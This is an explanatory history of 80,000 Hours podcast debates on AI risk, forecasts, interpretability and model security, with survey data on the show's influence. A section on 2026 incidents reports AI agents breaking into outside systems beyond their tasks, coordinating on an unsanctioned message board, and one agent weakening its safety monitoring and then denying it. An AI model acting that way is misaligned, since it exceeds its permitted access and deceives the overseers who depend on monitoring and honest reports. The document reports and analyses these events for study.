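Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought the standard case for worry was weaker than many people in EA believed. He had said so in a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), and went much further in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours conducted the interview about a year before its release in July 2020. Garfinkel concentrated on the version in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was influential and unusually detailed. It has roughly these premises:

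1. AI will pass quickly from modest abilities to abilities far beyond those of people.
2. An AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so a clever AI need not be a kind one. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable AI reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. This is known as instrumental convergence.

The conclusion is that people must work out how to give an AI the right goals before the jump, or the first very powerful AI will probably destroy their future.

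Garfinkel said this argument tends to assume a "brain in a box", a single system with general abilities like a person's that appears in a world otherwise much like today's. Like Christiano, he expected many systems with different strengths to become more general over years, so people would see small failures and learn from them. A commenter, Elliot, asked whether a lead of a few months might still be enough if one developer had a general AI directing many specialised ones. In his question session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel said he did not know how uneven progress would have to be for that to happen. He also did not expect rival AIs to keep each other in check, comparing people to endangered gorillas, which are no safer when human communities fight each other.

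Garfinkel also doubted that AI would advance suddenly by improving itself. AI research consists of many tasks, and he expected machines to take them over gradually. When Lempel asked what would happen if specialised AIs were particularly good at programming AI, Garfinkel answered with a broad point about doing science. Søren Elverlin, who replied with 80 minutes of video for an AI safety reading group, thought Lempel should have pressed Garfinkel on this question. Elverlin also said that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the earlier debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson on how suddenly AI would take off. Lempel pointed him to Garfinkel's written versions, which Elverlin had set aside and now agreed to read, but admitted that most listeners would probably only hear the episode.

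Garfinkel next disputed the idea that developers first build a powerful AI and then give it goals. He argued that in machine learning, the same training shapes an AI's abilities and its goals. If a cleaning robot's only goal were to minimise dust, its makers would notice the mistake before it could work a door knob, let alone take over the world. The writer Wei Dai replied that training the two together could make matters worse, because developers might know exactly which goals they wanted and still have no training method that produced them. Garfinkel agreed in principle, but thought nobody sane would knowingly deploy a system with the wrong goals. Elliot raised the harder case of an AI that seems well behaved until it is too powerful to stop. Garfinkel expected to see failed or harmless attempts at deception first.

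His last main objection was that even if most possible goals are dangerous, training is not necessarily likely to produce one of them. Similarly, most ways of assembling an aeroplane's parts produce something that cannot fly, but engineers do not choose among them at random. Elliot answered that an AI willing to gather power will achieve more than one that avoids it, so competition could push developers towards the dangerous kind.

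Another commenter argued that the old arguments were sound in the abstract but that people had applied them too directly. In the commenter's view, the arguments needed further premises about how developers would build AI and what goals that would produce. Garfinkel accepted much of this. He said the claims about goals and power were correct as usually stated, but "not nearly sufficient" to show a high risk. He still thought the claim about a sudden jump might be false. A newer argument, about what researchers call mesa-optimisation, is meant to supply the missing premises. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people pursue many other things, and training might likewise produce an AI with a goal of its own. Garfinkel thought this possible but not yet well worked out.

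He still supported work on AI. He called it a moral outrage that the world had spent less on AI safety and governance than on the 2017 film *The Boss Baby*. In the question session he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. This was 10 to 100 times lower than Ord's figure, but he thought it was more than high enough to justify a lot of work. He did not think everyone in EA should switch to AI, and he worried that people had deferred to one another too much about it. He remembered people seriously asking, around 2017, whether AGI would arrive before a new doctoral student could graduate. Others in the discussion disagreed about whether that mood had ever been common.

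By 2023 Garfinkel was acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), he was asked why anyone should expect to influence the long-term effects of AI, when people in 10,000 BC could hardly have steered the results of farming. He thought competition might well defeat such efforts again, but that the strongest reason to think AI might be different was the danger of it getting out of control. Earlier technological revolutions had posed no comparable threat of sudden catastrophe, and language models were becoming more capable and autonomous.

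### What the incidents of 2026 bear on

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic (2026) described four further break-ins in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the models were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration, and they discounted signs that their targets were real. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that in October an OpenAI agent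 had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

Failures short of catastrophe, including attempts at deception, came first, as Garfinkel had said they would. His other expectation, that developers would hold back until they had fixed such problems, looks weaker. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations only after models from several companies had entered outside systems. The incidents are also evidence for instrumental convergence, since the agents sought access and information that would help with their tasks but that nobody had asked them to get.

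The incidents do not show that AI systems have lasting goals or want power for its own sake. Most of the agents were taking hacking tests, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Failures that people discovered also can't show how often a more capable AI would hide one successfully. Someone who started with Garfinkel's estimate has reason to raise it, but the incidents alone don't justify any particular number.

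### Computing power and a date

Other guests tried to work out how soon powerful AI might arrive. In May 2020 Danny Hernandez, a researcher at OpenAI, discussed his measurements of growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. He and Amodei had found that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, a 300,000-fold rise. With Tom Brown, he had measured how much computing a program needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system that won a contest in 2012. By 2019 better algorithms had cut this by a factor of 44. Hardware improving at its traditional pace would have cut the cost only about 11-fold in that time.

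From 2012 to 2018 algorithms became about 25 times as efficient. Combined with a 300,000-fold increase in computing power, this gave the largest runs the equivalent of 7.5 million times as much computing power. The figure is rough, because progress on recognising images may not match progress elsewhere. Growth in computing power had to slow, since spending could not keep rising at that rate.

Ajeya Cotra used trends like these to forecast transformative AI, and discussed her forecast in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). She was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of EA's work on AI. Her method, biological anchors, starts from the computation a human brain performs, perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Over about 30 years, or a billion seconds, this comes to 10<sup>24</sup> operations.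 A dollar bought roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations in 2020, so the computing for one human upbringing would have cost $10 million. Developers could already afford that but had not built transformative AI, so she gave more weight to higher anchors. The highest, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations, was all the computation animals' brains performed during evolution.

A simplified example with numbers close to hers shows how to get a date from an anchor. If training a transformative AI with 2020's algorithms takes 10<sup>34</sup> operations, and a dollar buys 10<sup>17</sup> operations, the training costs $10<sup>17</sup>, more than a thousand times the world's annual output. If the price of computing and the amount needed both halve every two and a half years, the cost halves every 15 months, or 24 times in 30 years. By 2050 it is about $6 billion, which a large company could pay. If the requirement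 is a thousand times higher or lower, the date moves by only about 12 years.

Cotra combined several anchors and arrived at roughly even odds by 2050. Later in 2021 Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, objected that one can infer little from the brain's use of computation about a machine that works differently. This is a serious objection to the anchors, but much less so to the cost trends, which would eventually bring almost any requirement within reach. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to 2040.

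### Why it might deserve priority

How much money AI should get depends on moral views as well as forecasts. Cotra explained that Open Philanthropy divided its money between several moral outlooks and looked for the best opportunities within each, a practice called worldview diversification. One outlook gives great weight to future generations, another to people alive now, and another to animals. By longtermist reasoning, a tiny reduction in existential risk can outweigh any amount of help for the poor. Cotra took such arguments seriously but did not want to stake everything on them. She compared following them to riding "the train to crazy town", where people get off at different stops. Dividing the money limits the damage if one outlook is badly wrong, but it also means giving less to whichever is right.

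Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, who had ties to the show and to Anthropic, followed the argument further. In August 2021 he argued on the show that this could be humanity's most important century. He reasoned that AI that automated scientific research could greatly speed up invention, that people might then spread beyond Earth, and that the values of whoever was in charge at the start could last for a very long time. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He relied heavily on Cotra's report, so his agreement with her was not independent evidence.

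An obvious reason to doubt that this is the most important century is that very few people in history can have lived in the one that is. Karnofsky answered that the present is already strange. If the world economy kept growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be more than 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size, a multiple greater than the number of atoms in the galaxy, so growth cannot continue at today's rate for long. This is a good reply to anyone who expects the next few thousand years to resemble the last hundred, but it does not show that the change will come this century or that AI will cause it.

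In October 2021, Carl Shulman, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued for reducing extinction risk without relying on any view about distant generations. American agencies would pay up to about $4 million to save one citizen's life, so saving all 330 million would be worth about $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction this century is one in six, a relative 1% reduction in that risk is worth $2.2 trillion to Americans alone. If the risk is only 0.1%, the bottom of Garfinkel's range, the same proportional reduction is worth about $13 billion, assuming that the catastrophe would kill everyone.

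Shulman blamed much of the neglect on inexperience, since voters find it hard to judge the size of an unprecedented danger or how well politicians are handling it. Asteroids are a hopeful exception, although astronomers knew how to look for them. Ord had told Wiblin and colleagues that Congress backed a search with bipartisan support, and that astronomers had found about 95% of asteroids between one and ten kilometres across. Shulman's calculation estimates what a reduction in AI risk would be worth, but not whether any particular project can achieve one. It also shows only that the spending would pass an ordinary test of value for money. To rank it above every other cause, a donor would still need to compare it with what the same money could do elsewhere.

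### The forecasts five years later

Forecasters in late 2026 expected much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (2026) thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. It relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. Nextgov/FCW (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

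| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | March 2020 | AI more intelligent than humanity | 50% within a century |
| Ajeya Cotra | January 2021 | Transformative AI | about 50% by 2050 |
| Holden Karnofsky | August 2021 | Transformative AI | about 50% by 2060 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
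| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | about 2028 |

The rows do not all describe the same event. An AI could outperform experts for years before it changed the world as much as industrialization did, because companies take time to adopt new technology and build what it needs. On a later visit to the show, Cotra told Wiblin there was a "pretty good chance" that 2050 would differ from today as much as today differs from the time of hunter-gatherers. Still, different definitions do not easily explain a gap of two decades or more. The gap suggests that the guests of 2020 and 2021, who seemed bold to many listeners, were too cautious about timing. Earlier dates also weaken one of Garfinkel's reasons for optimism. He was counting on years of trial and error with moderately capable systems, and a gradual change that is nearly over by 2028 leaves little time for that.

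## Interpretability, security and the show's measured influence, 2021–2022

People learn little from trial and error with an AI system if they can't tell why it behaved as it did. When Chris Olah spoke to Wiblin in 2021, he had worked on this problem, on and off, for about seven years. His field, interpretability, is the study of which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. He had led OpenAI's interpretability team before leaving with several colleagues to start Anthropic, which then had 17 staff and no office. The episode, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, was his first podcast interview.

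### How a network recognises a dog

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the weights, which set how strongly each neuron excites or inhibits neurons in the next layer. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so an engineer can build a network that sorts photographs without knowing how it sorts them.

Olah tried to find out what individual neurons respond to and then interpret the weights between them. A feature, as he used the word, is usually one neuron that responds to something recognisable, such as a curve. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. It works like a small piece of a computer program, building later features out of earlier ones.

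To identify the feature a neuron detects, researchers start with an image of random noise and gradually change it to make the neuron fire more strongly. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire. Photographs that excite the neuron are a weaker guide because they also contain things that merely tend to appear alongside that feature.

Olah's worked example was a circuit for dog heads in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. *Zoom In*, the 2020 article behind much of the interview, describes such a head being put together from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. InceptionV1 has separate paths for heads that face left and heads that face right:

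1. Each path combines simpler features into a rough detector for a head facing its way.
2. At every later step the detector improves, and it also inhibits its opposite, because a head cannot face both ways at once.
3. A final neuron joins the two paths and fires for a dog's head facing in either direction.

In a made-up example, a photograph might supply 5 units of evidence for a left-facing head and 2 for a right-facing one. Each path subtracts the other's evidence, leaving the left detector at 3 and the right at 0, because these neurons cannot go below zero. The final neuron receives 3 and fires.

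Researchers understood some circuits well enough to write the weights by hand and substitute them for the originals in the network. This was a much harder test of their understanding than giving a plausible explanation of an image.

Olah wanted interpretability for safety because testers can only check situations they have thought of. A model might also behave well for a bad reason, such as to get reward from people rather than to help them. At best, researchers would understand a transformative AI completely and could confirm that it was not lying. If that proved impossible, they might still understand the part that handles social reasoning and check it for manipulation. Even catching some problems some of the time would give developers a chance to start again.

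Interpretability research had already found things inside models that nobody had thought to test for. In CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, Olah and his colleagues found neurons for almost every trait that American discrimination law protects, including religion, pregnancy and disability. Researchers worried about bias had mostly looked for race and gender. But Olah knew of no case where such a discovery had yet led anyone to improve a system.

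The main weakness was scale. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Olah saw ways to narrow the gap. Networks often contain many rotated copies of one feature, and treating the copies as one had simplified the curve-detecting circuits 50-fold. But the same reduction would still leave a model with 200 billion parameters 80,000 times larger than the largest circuit understood.

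In a later interview with the researcher Neel Nanda, 80,000 Hours estimated that the number of people working on interpretability had grown from a handful to potentially hundreds in five years. Nanda still thought the work useful but warned against relying on it as a complete solution. Anthropic has moved on to tracing circuits in language models, and Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* introduced tools that let outsiders explore the results. Olah's best outcome remains distant, since developers still need models' visible reasoning.

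### Olah's route without a degree

In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah explained that he started university but left to support an acquaintance whom police had wrongly accused of making bombs. He attended the trial full time until the court acquitted the man. In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked for two years. He thought the money mattered less than the approval it signalled, which won over the adults in his life.

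Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, then treated Olah much like a graduate student for six months or a year. Olah wrote to researchers he did not know, once spending about a week on one email, and visited laboratories to present his modest early results. A talk at Google led to a two-year internship at Google Brain.

He put some of his success down to combining illustration with machine-learning research. He was not exceptional at either, but for a while perhaps nobody else was as good at both together. He still told almost everyone who asked that they should go to university, making an exception for people who had already finished a large project with nobody pushing them. He also admitted that the field had been small and fast-growing when he entered it, which makes his route harder to copy than the engineering route that Ziegler and Olsson had described in 2018.

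### Models worth stealing

Olah advertised jobs at Anthropic in his first interview, including one for a security expert. Nova DasSarma, the company's lead systems architect, explained the need for one in an interview recorded in March 2022.

A trained model is a file of weights. Training a leading one could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to 80,000 Hours, yet the file might be only a few gigabytes and run on an ordinary laptop. Theft is a safety problem as well as a commercial one because the developer loses control of who uses the model and for what. OpenAI, for example, kept its models on its own computers and gave customers online access so that staff could monitor how they were used, which they couldn't do with a stolen copy.

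DasSarma worried about criminals, foreign states and disloyal employees. She described an attack on iPhones, by a state she did not name, that did not require the victim to click on anything. The attackers had built a working computer out of logic gates inside an image-compression format. But she thought attackers succeed most often by social means, such as making friends with an employee at a party, getting let into the building and plugging in a USB stick. A company can restrict access to the weights and watch for odd logins, but each restriction makes it harder for researchers to work quickly and collaborate.

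Wiblin asked whether laboratories should refrain from training models that would be disastrous if they leaked. DasSarma agreed that poor security was a reason not to, but she expected people to build such models anyway. She therefore wanted tools that would detect a theft in progress and contain it for longer.

Security staff also have to stop models from getting out. DasSarma said that nobody should want a new model "running arbitrary code with access to the network", and she thought standard practice in the industry was poor. In a scenario he called very speculative, Olah had imagined a model that was good at programming finding a security hole to get itself extra reward. The break-ins of 2026, at Hugging Face and elsewhere, confirmed both warnings.

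### The last interviews before ChatGPT

The 2021 episode with Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, gave newcomers a summary of the field. 80,000 Hours recommended the episode to people who knew a little about AI as well as to those who knew a lot.

Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, gave the last interview of the period. 80,000 Hours recorded it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and published it afterwards. In his introduction, Wiblin warned listeners that they might have to queue to try the new chatbot.

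Ngo noted that models were getting better at tasks they had not been trained on. He thought they would eventually do this by working out which actions lead to which outcomes. The better a model is at that, the more it matters that it aims at exactly the outcome people want, because its plans may otherwise include deceiving or harming them. When he asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, what an AI should do in a given situation, it could already write sensible plans, although writing a plan is easier than carrying one out. He did not think there were any very clear examples of deception yet.

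Critics often told Ngo that he was imagining machines as people. He replied that pursuing goals is not unique to humans, and that he could not see how a system would run a company without doing so. He also thought sceptics applied a double standard by dismissing the danger as speculative and then offering equally speculative solutions.

By this time, learning from human preferences had become the main work of OpenAI's alignment team. Amodei had described it on the show five years earlier as a little bit of progress.

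### What the surveys count

The effect of these interviews on their audience is harder to establish. The research organisation Rethink Priorities regularly asks people in EA where they first heard of it and which factor or factors were important for getting them involved. In *EA Survey 2020*, 1,912 people, or 88% of the sample, answered the question about where they first heard of EA. The next survey, which Sleegers and Moss reported in *EA Survey 2022*, had more than 3,500 respondents.

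| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First heard of EA through 80,000 Hours | 12.8% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| The same, without people who reached the survey through 80,000 Hours | about 8% | – | 11.5% |
| Called 80,000 Hours important for getting involved | just over 50% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| The same, without people who reached the survey through 80,000 Hours | about 45% | – | 53.2% |

In 2022 the charity ranked well ahead of personal contact with people in EA (44.0%) and EA groups (36.8%). Respondents chose 3.7 factors on average, so the 58.0% for 80,000 Hours does not mean it was decisive for most of them. A quarter of the 2020 respondents had reached the survey through a link from 80,000 Hours, so Rethink Priorities recalculated the results without them. This correction goes too far, because people strongly influenced by 80,000 Hours are also the most likely to see its links, but the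 charity still ranked first.

None of these figures isolates the podcast, because the answer people could choose was "80,000 Hours", which also covers its website, job board and career coaching. When people who had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours in 2022 explained how, they most often said they had been searching independently, for instance for "ethical careers". The website was the second most common explanation.

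In 2022, 62.6% of respondents who named a podcast as their introduction to EA, or about 145 people, named the one hosted by Sam Harris, a writer who had publicly pledged to give to effective charities. Fewer than 90 people, about 2.5% of the whole sample, named any other podcast, including 80,000 Hours' own. Some people may have heard of EA through a podcast without naming it. In 2024, Harris's podcast still accounted for about half of those who named one.

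A survey of people closer to AI work had similar results. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked 217 people who were doing longtermist work, or might do it, how they had come across EA or related ideas. About 2% mentioned podcasts, and everyone in the 80,000 Hours category had come through its website. But half of the respondents had met these ideas by 2015, two years before the podcast began, so it could not have introduced that half to them.

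The show is more likely to affect people who already have some interest in EA, by persuading them to work on AI or helping them see how, than to introduce people to EA. Few people who have never heard of EA will choose a conversation of more than two hours about neural networks, so first contact is probably a poor measure of the show's influence. Someone who discovered EA through a book by the philosopher Peter Singer, and changed career years later after hearing Christiano, would count under "book" in the question about first contact. The other question might record the episode under 80,000 Hours or under podcasts, but neither answer would show the change of career.

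Listening figures would measure the show's reach but not its effect. Career changes that people credit to an episode would be a better measure of effect, although nobody can be sure what those people would have done without it. For a single episode, the best evidence might come from employers. If Anthropic asked people who applied for the jobs Olah advertised how they had heard about them, their answers would be better evidence than any general survey of EA.

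There are a few individual examples of the show's influence. Olah recalled an earlier episode in which Tanya Singh said that an hour of her operations work freed up more than an hour of researchers' time, and he used her point to argue that engineers at Anthropic would do the same. On security, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* reported that many more people were approaching 80,000 Hours about the problem, and that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen. The show kept returning to the subject, and in March 2025 it brought together past guests, including DasSarma, in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). Interest in security and coverage of it clearly grew together, but demand from AI companies could explain both.

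### Complaints about its influence

Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, who was helping to assess the charity's impact over two years, asked people in EA how it had changed the community's direction. One answered that it had downgraded other causes without good reason, so that people who cared about global health or animals felt devalued and perhaps participated less. Another pointed out that animal welfare was in neither of the top two tiers of the charity's list of problems. In reply, 80,000 Hours agreed that driving people away from valuable work would be an important harm to consider.

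The 2022 survey data are evidence against part of this complaint. Among people who had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours, 28.6% gave global poverty the highest rating, compared with 28.7% of all respondents. For animal welfare, the figures were 9.6% and 11.8%. So the charity was not recruiting only people who cared about AI. But someone can rate poverty highly and still take a job in AI, and people who felt devalued and left EA are unlikely to have filled in the survey.

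Another worry is that the show sent able people to the companies building the technology. Amodei's 2017 episode ended with an appeal to work at places like OpenAI, and Olah's appeal was even more direct. Two of the three jobs Olah stressed were for engineers to run Anthropic's supercomputer. He said that making it 10% more efficient would be like giving millions of dollars to an organisation focused on safety. The same improvement would also help Anthropic train more powerful models.

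Wiblin raised this worry with Olah, who answered that ever larger models were practically inevitable and that they failed in ways that smaller ones did not. The largest sometimes gave false answers to questions they could answer correctly when asked differently. He said that researchers without access to such models would work one to three years behind. In his rough calculation, if Anthropic spent 50% of its effort on safety and another laboratory spent 5%, and access to the largest models made safety research 20 times as effective, Anthropic would get 200 times as much safety for the same total effort.

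The factor of 20 was only a supposition, and Olah accepted that a company's effect on the race could matter more than how it divides its work. He also argued that if large models turned out to be inherently dangerous, only people who worked on them could produce evidence strong enough to justify a drastic slowdown. That argument looks stronger since Amodei called for a slowdown in 2026, but Anthropic had by then helped to set the pace of the race and its own delay was short, so there is clearer evidence so far of acceleration than of restraint.

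Ngo faced a similar question about OpenAI. He said the line between safety research and research that makes AI more capable was blurrier than people used to think. When Wiblin asked whether he would like progress to go faster or slower, he did not choose, but said he wanted the field to be more scientific.

Critics could also point to how closely the show's funder, guests and favoured employers were connected. A commenter on *EA Survey 2022* estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent at least $211 million on growing the longtermist community, including the $2.6 million that 80,000 Hours spent on marketing in 2022. Cotra and Karnofsky, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, were guests on the show. Karnofsky had known Amodei since Amodei was a graduate student giving away part of his stipend, and the two had dinner with Olah around 2012. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who cared a lot about AI safety,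 led Anthropic's first large funding round.

These ties are more likely to have influenced who appeared on the show than to have softened the interviews. Wiblin asked Olah and Ngo the awkward question about their employers, and the show gave Garfinkel hours to criticise the standard case for worry. When several guests agree that AI companies need more safety-minded staff, their agreement is weaker evidence if they have known and funded one another for years. The marketing money also makes the surveys harder to interpret, since advertising may account for some of the charity's growing share.

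In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus more on AGI. The decision went against people who wanted the charity to give poverty or animal welfare equal standing, but the announcement made its priorities clear.
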